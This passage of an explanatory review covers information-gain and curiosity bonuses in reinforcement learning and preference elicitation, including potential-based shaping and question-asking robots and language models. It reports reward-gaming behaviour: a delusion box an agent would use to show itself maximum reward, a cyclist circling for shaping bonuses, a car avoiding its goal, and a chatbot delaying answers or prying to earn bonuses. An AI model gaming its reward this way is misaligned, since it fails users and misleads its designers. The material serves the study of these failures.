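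An ensemble takes less computation than exact Bayesian inference but more than a single predictor. In the experiments in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters and the single predictor had 2.65 million.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, explain why disagreement approximates information gain. The expected gain from an observation is

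uncertainty about the observation − uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true model

For a coin known to be fair, this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Sekar and colleagues assume that the amount of noise is the same everywhere, which makes the second term constant. The first term is largest where the models' predictions differ most.

Their agent, Plan2Explore, uses this to choose where to explore in advance. Most earlier agents calculated the bonus only after reaching a state, when it was already less novel. Plan2Explore simulates possible futures in its world model and heads for states where it expects the models to disagree. It explores without any task reward. The researchers then give it a task, and it trains a policy for that task entirely inside the world model.

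On 20 simulated control tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000, Plan2Explore averaged 564. An agent that explored using prediction error averaged 489, and one that explored at random averaged 342. An agent that received the task reward throughout training averaged 695. But the prediction-error agent beat Plan2Explore on 8 of the 20 tasks, and about half of Plan2Explore's average lead over it came from a single task, swinging up a pendulum, where Plan2Explore scored 793 and the prediction-error agent scored 57.

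Plan2Explore's clearer advantage was flexibility. An agent trained only to make the simulated cheetah run forward failed when the researchers asked for running backward or flipping, while Plan2Explore did well on all of these. Broad knowledge is useful when the agent doesn't yet know its task. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) builds on this approach by using a world model to guide a robot towards experiences that will improve its vision.

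### Agents with no reward except knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Unlike Plan2Explore, which eventually receives a task, this agent never does. It is a theoretical agent based on Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives each a probability, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

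Orseau's first agent sought surprising observations, which works if the world is deterministic. Each candidate environment then predicts exactly one outcome, so the agent can be surprised only because it doesn't know which environment it is in. If environments with a combined probability of ¼ predicted what the agent just saw, the surprise is 2 bits, and so is the information gain from ruling out the others. In a world with real randomness, an observation can be surprising without helping the agent identify its environment. Orseau acknowledged in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that this agent might stare forever at the random static on a detuned television.

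In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter replaced surprise with expected KL divergence as the agent's reward. They proved that this agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since an agent in a trap soon has nothing left to learn.

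A knowledge-seeking agent also has no reason to deceive itself. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent choose its own inputs. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would use the box to show itself the maximum reward, whatever was happening outside. A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing this way, because it already knows what it has told the box to display. Once it has learned how the box works, it can learn more by looking at the world. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking one behaved completely as expected.

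This protection relies on the agent updating its beliefs correctly. A trained network that computes its bonus from an imperfect model could still earn that bonus by moving from one false belief to another. An agent with accurate beliefs also isn't necessarily helpful. A knowledge-seeking agent's goal doesn't penalize an informative experiment for harming someone, as long as the agent can still learn more afterward.

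### When thorough exploration is fatal

Schmidhuber explicitly set aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat", but Cohen and colleagues proved that it does under certain conditions. Their theorem is about agents that seek reward and explore thoroughly enough to be "asymptotically optimal". This means that in every computable environment, the gap between the reward the agent can expect and the best it could still achieve from its current position must shrink to zero. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this standard, because even the best policy can't get it out.

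The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and because he never tried, he could never rule it out. An asymptotically optimal agent can't leave such a possibility untested. If it stops trying some course of action, there is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. In that environment the agent would fall short of the best possible reward forever, which contradicts its guarantee. It must therefore never stop trying any course of action that it keeps getting the opportunity to try.

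If one of those courses of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, that chance is below 1% after 500 tries, and it keeps falling toward zero. The agent can survive indefinitely only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that has no way to destroy itself can't do much else either. The proof works for any event. For example, the agent will either eventually injure a bystander or become unable to.

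The result depends on several assumptions:

- The guarantee covers every computable environment, so the agent can't rule out any of them in advance.
- The agent has a single, endless life without resets.
- The real environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward forever. The known asymptotically optimal agents explore so much that the result holds for them even without this assumption.

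Two of those known agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore by maximizing expected information gain. The theorem doesn't directly cover Orseau's pure knowledge-seeker, which has no guarantee about reward. That agent would gain no more knowledge if it were destroyed, so it has reason to avoid traps, but it can avoid one only if its beliefs indicate some danger beforehand.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has a safe action worth 0.5 per step and an untested one that might start to yield 1 per step at some unknown time, or might never yield anything. At the start, trying the untested action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever yield anything falls to 1 in 103, and the expected gain from another try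 is less than the reward the agent would give up to make it. Following the value-of-information rule, the agent then keeps to the safe action, even though this may be the wrong choice.

VIME and Plan2Explore have no guarantee that covers every computable environment. They train for a limited time in simulators that reset after each attempt, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will destroy anything. Their exploration is harmless largely because of these resets. Even the real robot arm had a person to put new objects on the table. A simulated user can also be reset after each conversation, but a real user who reveals a secret to a chatbot can't take it back.

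As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. They proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that it defers to the mentor less and less often.

They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, some with rewards and some with traps that made the agent lose 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor knew every danger in advance. Mentee's own choices are also not guaranteed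 to be safe, because it may misjudge a situation that the mentor never showed it.

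## Adding a bonus without changing the goal

An agent with an information-gain bonus earns nothing for watching static, but the bonus can still draw it away from its task. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small map. The agent earns 1 for each step it spends at a spot near the top, while a corridor along the bottom contains objects that are irrelevant to the task but stay novel because they move to new random places in each episode. Over five training runs, agents with an RND bonus did worse on average than agents with no bonus, because the corridor distracted them.

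### Choosing and fading the bonus weight

The simplest safeguard is to keep λ small. In the fitness example, the agent still chose the more useful question for any λ below about 0.19. But small bonuses add up when the agent can keep collecting them, as with the button that changes the television's channel. A very small λ can also make the bonus irrelevant, as it did for VIME in the valley task.

Chen and colleagues tried several weights for the bonus on a selection of Atari games, and none worked well in every game. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward helped a lot in James Bond but hurt performance in Yars' Revenge. The best weight was also hard to guess. Researchers regard James Bond as easy to explore, yet a bonus larger than the task reward worked better there than a very small one.

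A designer can also start with a large λ and gradually reduce it. Once λ reaches zero, only the task reward counts, so the bonus can no longer change which policy is best. In the Atari tests, a λ that fell steadily during training did better than a constant one. But a schedule requires the designer to decide beforehand when exploration will stop being useful. In most games the agent needed less exploration as training went on, but in Carnival, scores jumped near the end of training, just as the agent began to explore more.

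### Using the bonus only while it helps

Chen and colleagues replaced the schedule with a constraint. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest combined task reward and bonus, among those that earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on the task reward alone. The bonus therefore affects only the choice among policies that do the task equally well.

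Nobody knows in advance how much task reward the best policy would earn, so EIPO estimates it by training two policies. One trains on the task reward alone. The other, the curious policy, trains on

r = (1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward

where α is never negative. The policies take turns collecting experience, and each also learns from what the other has collected. From time to time, EIPO compares how much task reward they earn. If the curious policy earns less, α rises and the bonus counts for less. If it earns more, α falls. Raising α from 0 to 9 has the same effect on the best policy as cutting λ from 1 to 0.1.

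On the small map, α fell until the agent found the reward at the top and later rose again. Chen and colleagues then ran the method on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, and estimated how likely one method was to beat another:

| Comparison | Chance that the method named first scores higher |
|---|---|
| RND with a constant λ against no bonus | 49% |
| EIPO with RND against no bonus | 65% |
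| EIPO with RND against RND with a fading λ | 59% |

The 49% is consistent with the finding of Taïga and colleagues that bonuses hurt about as often as they help. EIPO's advantage seems to come mostly from avoiding that harm. On the games where RND already beat having no bonus, EIPO's average score was only 2% above that of the best constant-λ version, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues used the ICM bonus instead of RND.

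EIPO offers no guarantee, because it compares the curious policy with another policy still in training rather than with the best possible policy. It also needs a task reward that can be measured reliably. InfoPO, a method for training agents that ask their users questions, similarly uses a gate to adjust its bonus.

### Rewarding changes in a score

A designer can guarantee that a bonus doesn't change the goal by restricting the bonus's form instead of its size. Agents that repeated the same behaviour to collect bonuses showed why this guarantee is needed. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it, let go and touch it again. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a 1999 paper of the same name, describes a real case from 1998. Two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding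 towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen gives a numerical example of the problem. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1 in total. Without discounting, the cyclist can repeat this forever and eventually collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the step back also loses 3, the round trip earns −2 and the cyclist has no reason to make it.

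Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state a score φ, called its potential, such as its closeness to the goal. The bonus is the discounted change in the score:

bonus = γφ(next state) − φ(current state)

To see why this is safe, add up the bonuses for the first three steps, discounting each one in the usual way:

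[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)]

The γφ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γφ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens with s₂. Only the two ends survive. After N steps, the total is

γᴺφ(last state) − φ(first state)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential has an upper and lower limit, the term for the last state shrinks to zero. This leaves only −φ(first state), which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds for any λ, because multiplying a potential by a constant gives another potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of a different form makes a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

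A bonus with a fixed total can still speed up learning because it arrives early. The agent can learn whether a move was good right after making it, when the task reward might not come for another hundred moves. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) proves that, for agents that keep a table of how much reward they expect from each action, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting the table with better guesses.

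The ideal guess would be the true value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can still expect from it. Ng and colleagues tried a rough version on a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time. They estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. This cut the learning time substantially. The benefit can be smaller on harder problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses barely sped up learning for a humanoid robot, but that learning depended much less on how heavily the bonus was weighted than it did with ordinary bonuses, as the theory predicts.

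### Scores for beliefs

A chatbot can't give its user's hidden type a score, because it doesn't know the type. It can score its own belief. Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013), extended the rule in this way:

bonus = γφ(next belief) − φ(current belief)

The potential might be how certain the agent is of its belief, so it earns a bonus when it becomes more certain and loses the bonus if it becomes less certain. These gains and losses cancel in the same way as before.

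Take a conversation of three turns with a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. The user model gives the correct type a probability of 0.5 at the start, then 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. A designer could reward the chatbot for each gain in this probability or for its level above chance, which is 0.5. Leaving out discounting, the bonuses are:

| | Probability of the correct type | Bonus for the gain | Bonus for the level above chance |
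|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | – | – |
| Turn 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Turn 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Turn 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ten more turns at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 4.0 |

With the level bonus, a chatbot gets another 0.4 for every extra turn it keeps the user talking, even if it learns nothing more, while the gain bonus adds nothing for those turns.

The chatbot must also lose reward when the probability falls. Otherwise it could earn reward twice for the same gain, as the health coach can with its bonus for falling entropy.

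### When the conversation ends

The proof for endless tasks relied on the last state's term shrinking to zero. A conversation stops after a few turns, so the term doesn't reach zero. In the example, the chatbot keeps a bonus of 0.4 for what it knows about the user when the conversation ends, which depends on what it chose to ask.

That can change the best policy. Suppose a user only wants to know when a pharmacy closes. Answering at once earns a task reward of 1. Spending three turns learning about the user first, as in the table, earns 0.9 because it wastes the user's time. With the gain bonus at λ = 1, answering at once still earns 1, but learning about the user first earns 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The chatbot learns to delay the answer whenever λ is above 0.25.

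*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) analyses this problem and gives an example with two exits. The first exit gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a state with a potential of 0, the first exit is worth 100 + 10γ and the second is worth 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second for any γ above about 0.1.

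The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. In the pharmacy example, let the potential be the probability of the correct type. Answering immediately then changes the potential from 0.5 to 0, which gives a bonus of −0.5. The bonuses along the detour are 0.3, 0 and −0.8, which also add up to −0.5. Answering immediately is now worth 0.5 and the detour 0.4, so the chatbot answers immediately. Grześ had earlier suggested cancelling the bonus for the final step instead, but the agent then keeps whatever potential it had just before the end, so the same problem occurs one step earlier.

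Endless tasks don't need this correction because the agent loses the potential gradually. An agent that stays in a state with potential φ receives γφ − φ at every step, a small loss whose discounted sum is exactly −φ. If the episode ends, the agent avoids the remaining losses, so setting the final potential to zero subtracts them all at once. The rule applies to every kind of ending, including a limit on the number of turns. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

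Later work treats the condition as standard. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes it as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite, and says the potential may otherwise change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a designer who uses a learned potential has to explicitly set it to zero at the end of an episode, since learning may not produce that value. This applies to most user models, whose output doesn't automatically become zero when the user leaves.

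When a task's only reward is at the goal, the correction of setting the final potential to zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same total reward, whether the agent nearly got there or never moved in the right direction. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps the final potential, giving up the guarantee in return for faster learning. For a chatbot, this means that a bonus with this correction can help assign credit to the right turn during training, but it can't give a conversation with more learning a higher total score.

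Eck and colleagues had good reason to keep the final potential, because their agents repeatedly planned a few steps ahead instead of learning policies. The potential at the end of each short plan stood in for the rewards beyond it. In one test, an agent on a grid earned 10 for sampling a good rock, lost 10 for sampling a bad one, and earned 10 for leaving. With short plans and no bonus, it tended to leave as soon as it could. A potential that favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving raised its total task reward considerably. Grześ notes that Eck and colleagues' guarantee for limited planning holds only as the number of planning steps approaches infinity. CURIO relies on Eck and colleagues' theorem and rewards plain gains at each turn, so whether the guarantee covers it depends on how its training treats the last turn.

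Even with the correction, the guarantee applies only to the task reward as the designer wrote it. If raters never mark a chatbot down for prying, the best policy under that reward may pry with or without a bonus.

### Information and opportunity

Potentials over beliefs reward an agent for what it knows about its current situation. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the idea to everything an agent learns during training. It models training as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state includes the agent's current position and its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. An agent that acts optimally in a BAMDP explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

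Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. Moving between the plants subtracts 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420, while going to the bush and staying there regardless of what it finds is worth 280 on average. A caterpillar that compares only these two plans never leaves the weed. But checking the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth about 600. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common learning algorithms make the same mistake because they don't account for being able to change their policy after learning something. A curiosity bonus can compensate for this.

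They split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts:

- The value of information is how much more reward an optimal agent can expect from its current position because of what it has learned since the start.
- The value of opportunity is how much reward it could expect from that position if it had learned nothing.

For a flight-booking assistant, knowing the user's deadline has value of information, and having the right booking page open has value of opportunity. Value of information here refers to knowledge the agent already has, whereas decision theory applies the term to a question before the agent asks it. Bonuses for novelty, prediction error and information gain are meant to signal the value of information, and a bonus for getting closer to a goal signals the value of opportunity. A bonus misleads the agent when it measures either value badly. For example, a noisy television produces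 large prediction errors but no useful information, so a bonus for prediction error rewards the agent for watching it.

To keep such a bonus from changing the goal, Lidayan and colleagues make it the discounted change in a potential that can depend on the whole history. They proved that in meta-learning, where one program trains another to learn well, a bonus of this form never changes which way of learning is best, and that no other form guarantees this for every problem. They also proved that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the bonus eventually makes no noticeable difference to the best policy if the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and after that no policy can earn much by increasing it.

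### Bandits, levers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues tested the meta-learning result on a gambling problem with two levers. One lever pays out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the learner has ten pulls to profit from the better one. Early in training, learners switched levers too often, so the researchers tried a bonus based on how many times the learner had pulled whichever lever paid out first. Learners improved faster and still reached the best strategy when the bonus was used as a potential, set to zero after the tenth pull. When it was added as a plain reward, they learned to stick with the first lever that paid out, even if it was the bad one, and never reached the best strategy.

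In another test, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers and then settled on the right one. With a plain reward for varied choices, the agent kept switching between the right lever and useless ones.

The Mountain Car task is the valley problem that VIME also faced, in a version where the car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. Its engine is too weak to climb straight to the goal, so it first has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses over ten runs each:

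| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain reward for distance from the bottom of the valley | The car climbed higher early on, then learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus |
| Change in the current distance | The best policy stayed the same, but the bonus didn't help learning |
| Change in the greatest distance so far | The car learned to reach the goal sooner, and the best policy stayed the same |

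Rewarding the change in current distance probably failed because the car lost reward each time it rolled back, which it must do to build up speed. The greatest distance so far never falls, so rewarding its change let the car roll back without a penalty. The plain reward's effect also depended on its weight, whereas rewarding the change in greatest distance was safe at any weight.

Reaching the goal ends the episode early, which could again have left the car with a different final potential. So at the last step, Lidayan and colleagues added all the bonuses the car would have received by staying where it was until step 200. They didn't set the potential to zero, because what the car had learned was still useful in the next episode.

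### Converting the noisy-television bonus

A prediction-error bonus can't serve as a potential that never falls, since the error rises when the agent looks at the television and drops when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues replaced it with two potentials. One measures how unfamiliar the current state is to a fixed model, so an agent that goes to the television gains a bonus on arriving, gains nothing more by staying, and loses the bonus on leaving. The other is the best accuracy the agent's world model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases, and watching random channels can't keep raising that accuracy.

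The researchers tested this in a row of eight states with the reward at the far end. Near the start was a "television", where one action moved the agent at random between two states. With a large enough prediction-error bonus, the agent reliably learned to watch the television and earned almost no task reward. With the converted bonus, it found the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus and kept collecting it. The test was tiny, and they chose by hand which states would look unfamiliar. A large environment would need a learned model of novelty, held fixed within each episode.

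The condition that the potential never falls is harder to meet with people. A chatbot starts with no knowledge of a new user, so a potential based on that knowledge falls whenever a new user arrives. If the chatbot will never meet the user again, the designer can set the final potential to zero, as Grześ recommends. If it remembers a returning user, what it learned keeps some of its value. Lidayan and colleagues make a similar objection to Forbes, Gupta and colleagues' *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), whose method cancels all earlier bonuses at the end of each episode. A designer could instead treat all conversations with one person as a single episode and set the potential to zero only when the chatbot deletes what it knows about them.

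## Robots and language models that choose the most informative question

The guarantees for potential-based bonuses matter because the agent trains on the bonus, but a system can also use information gain without training on it. The system generates candidate questions, estimates how much the answer to each would change its belief, and asks the one with the largest estimated change. There is no bonus weight to set, and no policy that could learn to pursue the bonus. Roboticists developed this method for robots that must learn how their owners want a task done, such as how fast to move or how far to stay from the dishes.

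### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most people can't easily demonstrate a movement with a many-jointed robot arm or give one a score. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people for comparisons instead. The person sees two trajectories, which are complete movements of a robot or car, and picks the better one. The system infers a reward function from a series of these choices.

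The usual model describes a trajectory by a few features, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them:

R = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The weights w represent how much this person cares about each feature. The person picks trajectory A over trajectory B with probability

P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

This is the formula that gives a chatbot's answer a 73% chance of being picked over one that scores one point lower. The robot keeps a belief about the weights and updates it with Bayes' rule after each choice.

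Many pairs of trajectories teach the robot almost nothing, so Sadigh and colleagues had it choose the pair that would rule out as much of the remaining range of weights as possible. They called this maximizing the volume removed. In simulated driving, the system reached the right reward function faster than methods that didn't actively choose their questions.

### Questions a person can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this criterion. Suppose a robot knows only that its owner's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would split this range in half, but nobody can tell those speeds apart.

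The flaw is visible in the formula. If the robot thinks the person will pick the first option with probability p, the volume-removal score of a question with two options is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The score is highest, at 0.5, when p is 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a choice between two identical trajectories reaches this maximum. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question tended to get stuck on a more useful one.

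They replaced the score with information gain about the weights, which they wrote as a difference:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty about the answer

The second term is an average over the weights the person might have. A question is good if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the owner is equally likely to prefer fast or slow movement. If the robot asks them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, each type of owner picks the option that suits them 55% of the time. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the owner's is 0.993 bits, so the information gain is 0.007 bits. If the choice is between 2 and 8 metres per second, each type picks the option that suits them 95% of the time, and the gain is 0.71 bits, about a hundred times as much.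 The volume-removal score is 0.5 for both questions.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two criteria with 15 people on a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and with 12 people on a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each criterion, without knowing which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. Volume removal produced several pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from the information-gain questions.

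In simulations, the information-gain questions drew far fewer wrong answers than volume removal's, but volume removal is a weak baseline given its flaw, and they drew only slightly fewer than questions chosen at random. The information-gain criterion also relies on the model of how people choose, so the robot will misjudge which questions are easy for someone the model describes badly. Bıyık and colleagues added a penalty for each question, so that the robot stops asking when no question would provide enough information to outweigh it.

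A system can also learn more from richer answers. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people taught a system a driving style by comparing two trajectories and indicating which feature mattered to their choice. The system learned a reward closer to their preferences than it did from comparisons alone, and people reported a better experience teaching it.

Information gain serves people fairly well in these studies partly because the robot is uncertain only about the weights in the reward function, all of which can affect how it should move. It has no reason to ask anything like the fitness assistant's question about where the user grew up.

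### A bonus for disagreement about what people want

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did train a robot on a bonus for uncertainty about preferences. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models on the same comparisons, with different starting weights and different random batches of the data. The robot then trains on

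r = mean of the three predictions + λ × standard deviation of the three predictions

If the models score a movement 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. With λ at its starting value of 0.05, the bonus adds only 0.012. The bonus then shrinks during training, because λ falls by a fixed fraction at every step and the models agree more as they learn from more comparisons.

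The models in Pathak and colleagues' disagreement bonus predict what will happen next, while RUNE's models predict how much the teacher would like it. A robot that trains with RUNE therefore tries behaviour that the teacher's comparisons have not yet covered, which gives the teacher more useful clips to compare.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks with five runs per method. These are the average success rates at the smaller of the two comparison budgets they tried for each task:

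| Task | Comparisons | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

Any one of these gaps could be luck; success rates for unlocking the door, for example, varied by about 40 percentage points between runs. But across both budgets, RUNE had the higher average in 12 of 14 comparisons and tied in the other two. Bonuses for novelty in the environment, including ICM, also sped up learning, though less than RUNE.

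The teacher in these experiments was a program, not a person. It had access to the true reward and always picked the better clip, however alike the two were. It could also answer any number of questions, whereas a person taking ten seconds per comparison would need about 28 hours to make 10,000. The experiments show that a bonus for uncertainty about preferences can help a robot learn from a perfect teacher, but they don't show how well it would work with the hesitant teachers that Bıyık and colleagues had in mind.

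### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A robot that has watched a person do a task already knows something about what the person wants, but that knowledge may be uneven. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee. The person steers carefully around a laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. The robot may conclude that closeness to people doesn't matter, and then has to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

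Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups. An earlier method detects from the demonstrations which features the person handled consistently and which they neglected, and a language model judges which ones, such as the distance to an apple on the table, are irrelevant to the task. Before asking anything, the robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about people, and assumes that the weight on the apple is close to zero. Merker and colleagues call this adjusted belief an informed prior. The formula for information gain stays the same, but it now gives higher values to questions about people, because the robot's remaining uncertainty is about them.

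The robot can also explain its questions. Before the comparisons, it tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on that one.

In simulations, the informed prior improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people, using a 2×2 within-subjects design. Each participant taught the robot with and without the informed prior, and with and without explanations, which makes four conditions. Each condition had two tasks, one in which the earlier teaching had neglected the laptop and one in which it had neglected the person, with ten questions per task. Each participant therefore made 80 comparisons. The study tested six hypotheses:

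| Hypothesis | Supported? |
|---|---|
| The informed prior improves the learned reward | Yes |
| Explanations improve the learned reward | Yes |
| Explanations make the questions easier to answer | Yes |
| Explanations make the purpose of the questions clearer | Yes |
| Explanations help people feel they can express what the robot needs to learn | No |
| People prefer to have explanations | No |

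The informed prior and the explanations also strengthened each other's effect on the learned reward. The prior helped the robot learn by choosing better questions, but only the explanations, which told participants what the questions were for, reduced the workload they reported. On a scale from 0 to 100, reported workload averaged about 17 with explanations and about 25 without, whether or not the robot used the prior.

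Participants differed in their opinions of the explanations. One found it "definitely easier to teach the robot" when they knew what it was unsure about. Another wasn't certain how much priority to give the named feature, and a third liked weighing up all the features together. The explanations had a similar drawback in some simulations. Learning peaked after a few questions and then got worse, because the robot could no longer learn from the answers how to balance the neglected feature against the others. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference for explanations.

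The test was favourable in two ways. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features, and they told participants the robot's goals, so the answers didn't reflect the participants' own tastes.

Merker and colleagues also compared their participants with people in an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for moving the arm, but the difference in overall workload was too small to distinguish from chance. The questions appeared as animations because a real arm can't safely perform every movement worth asking about. Using animations is an advantage over a bonus like RUNE's, which the robot receives only by carrying out the uncertain behaviour.

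### Language models that ask people directly

A language model can ask about anything, so it doesn't need a designer to list the features first. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this with generative active task elicitation (GATE). They instructed GPT-4 to ask whatever would reveal the most beyond what the person had already answered. They didn't train the model or calculate information gain.

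They recruited 388 people and gave each up to five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 asked some of them yes-or-no questions, asked others open questions, and gave others specific cases to judge. The rest wrote a description of their preferences or, for the articles, labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had supplied earlier.

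Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions on all three subjects, although the difference on the bread question could have been due to chance. The other kinds of question did better than descriptions in most comparisons, but not all. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description. Yes-or-no questions and specific cases were among the least demanding.

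People also overestimated how well they had described what they wanted. Those who wrote about their taste in articles rated the coverage of their description at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 after. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Users often don't realize they have left something out, which is a good reason to ask them questions.

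Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 playing the users. The simulated users ranked the methods much as people did for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. A questioning strategy that works on simulated users may therefore fail on real ones, and the risk seems greatest where the answers are most personal.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a small language model to ask better questions. Their reward depends on the final answer and makes no direct use of a belief about the user. For each task and each invented user, GPT-4 reads the user's full profile and writes an ideal answer. The small model, which can't see the profile, talks with another language model that plays the user. The score of the conversation is

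log P(ideal answer | task, conversation)

as calculated by the original, untrained version of the small model. A question scores well if the reply makes the ideal answer easier to predict.

In each round of training, the model holds ten conversations of up to three turns for each pair of task and user, then learns to imitate the questions it asked in the highest-scoring of the ten. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. When a different language model played the user, the figure fell to 65% or less. All the users were simulated, and GPT-4 had also written the ideal answers.

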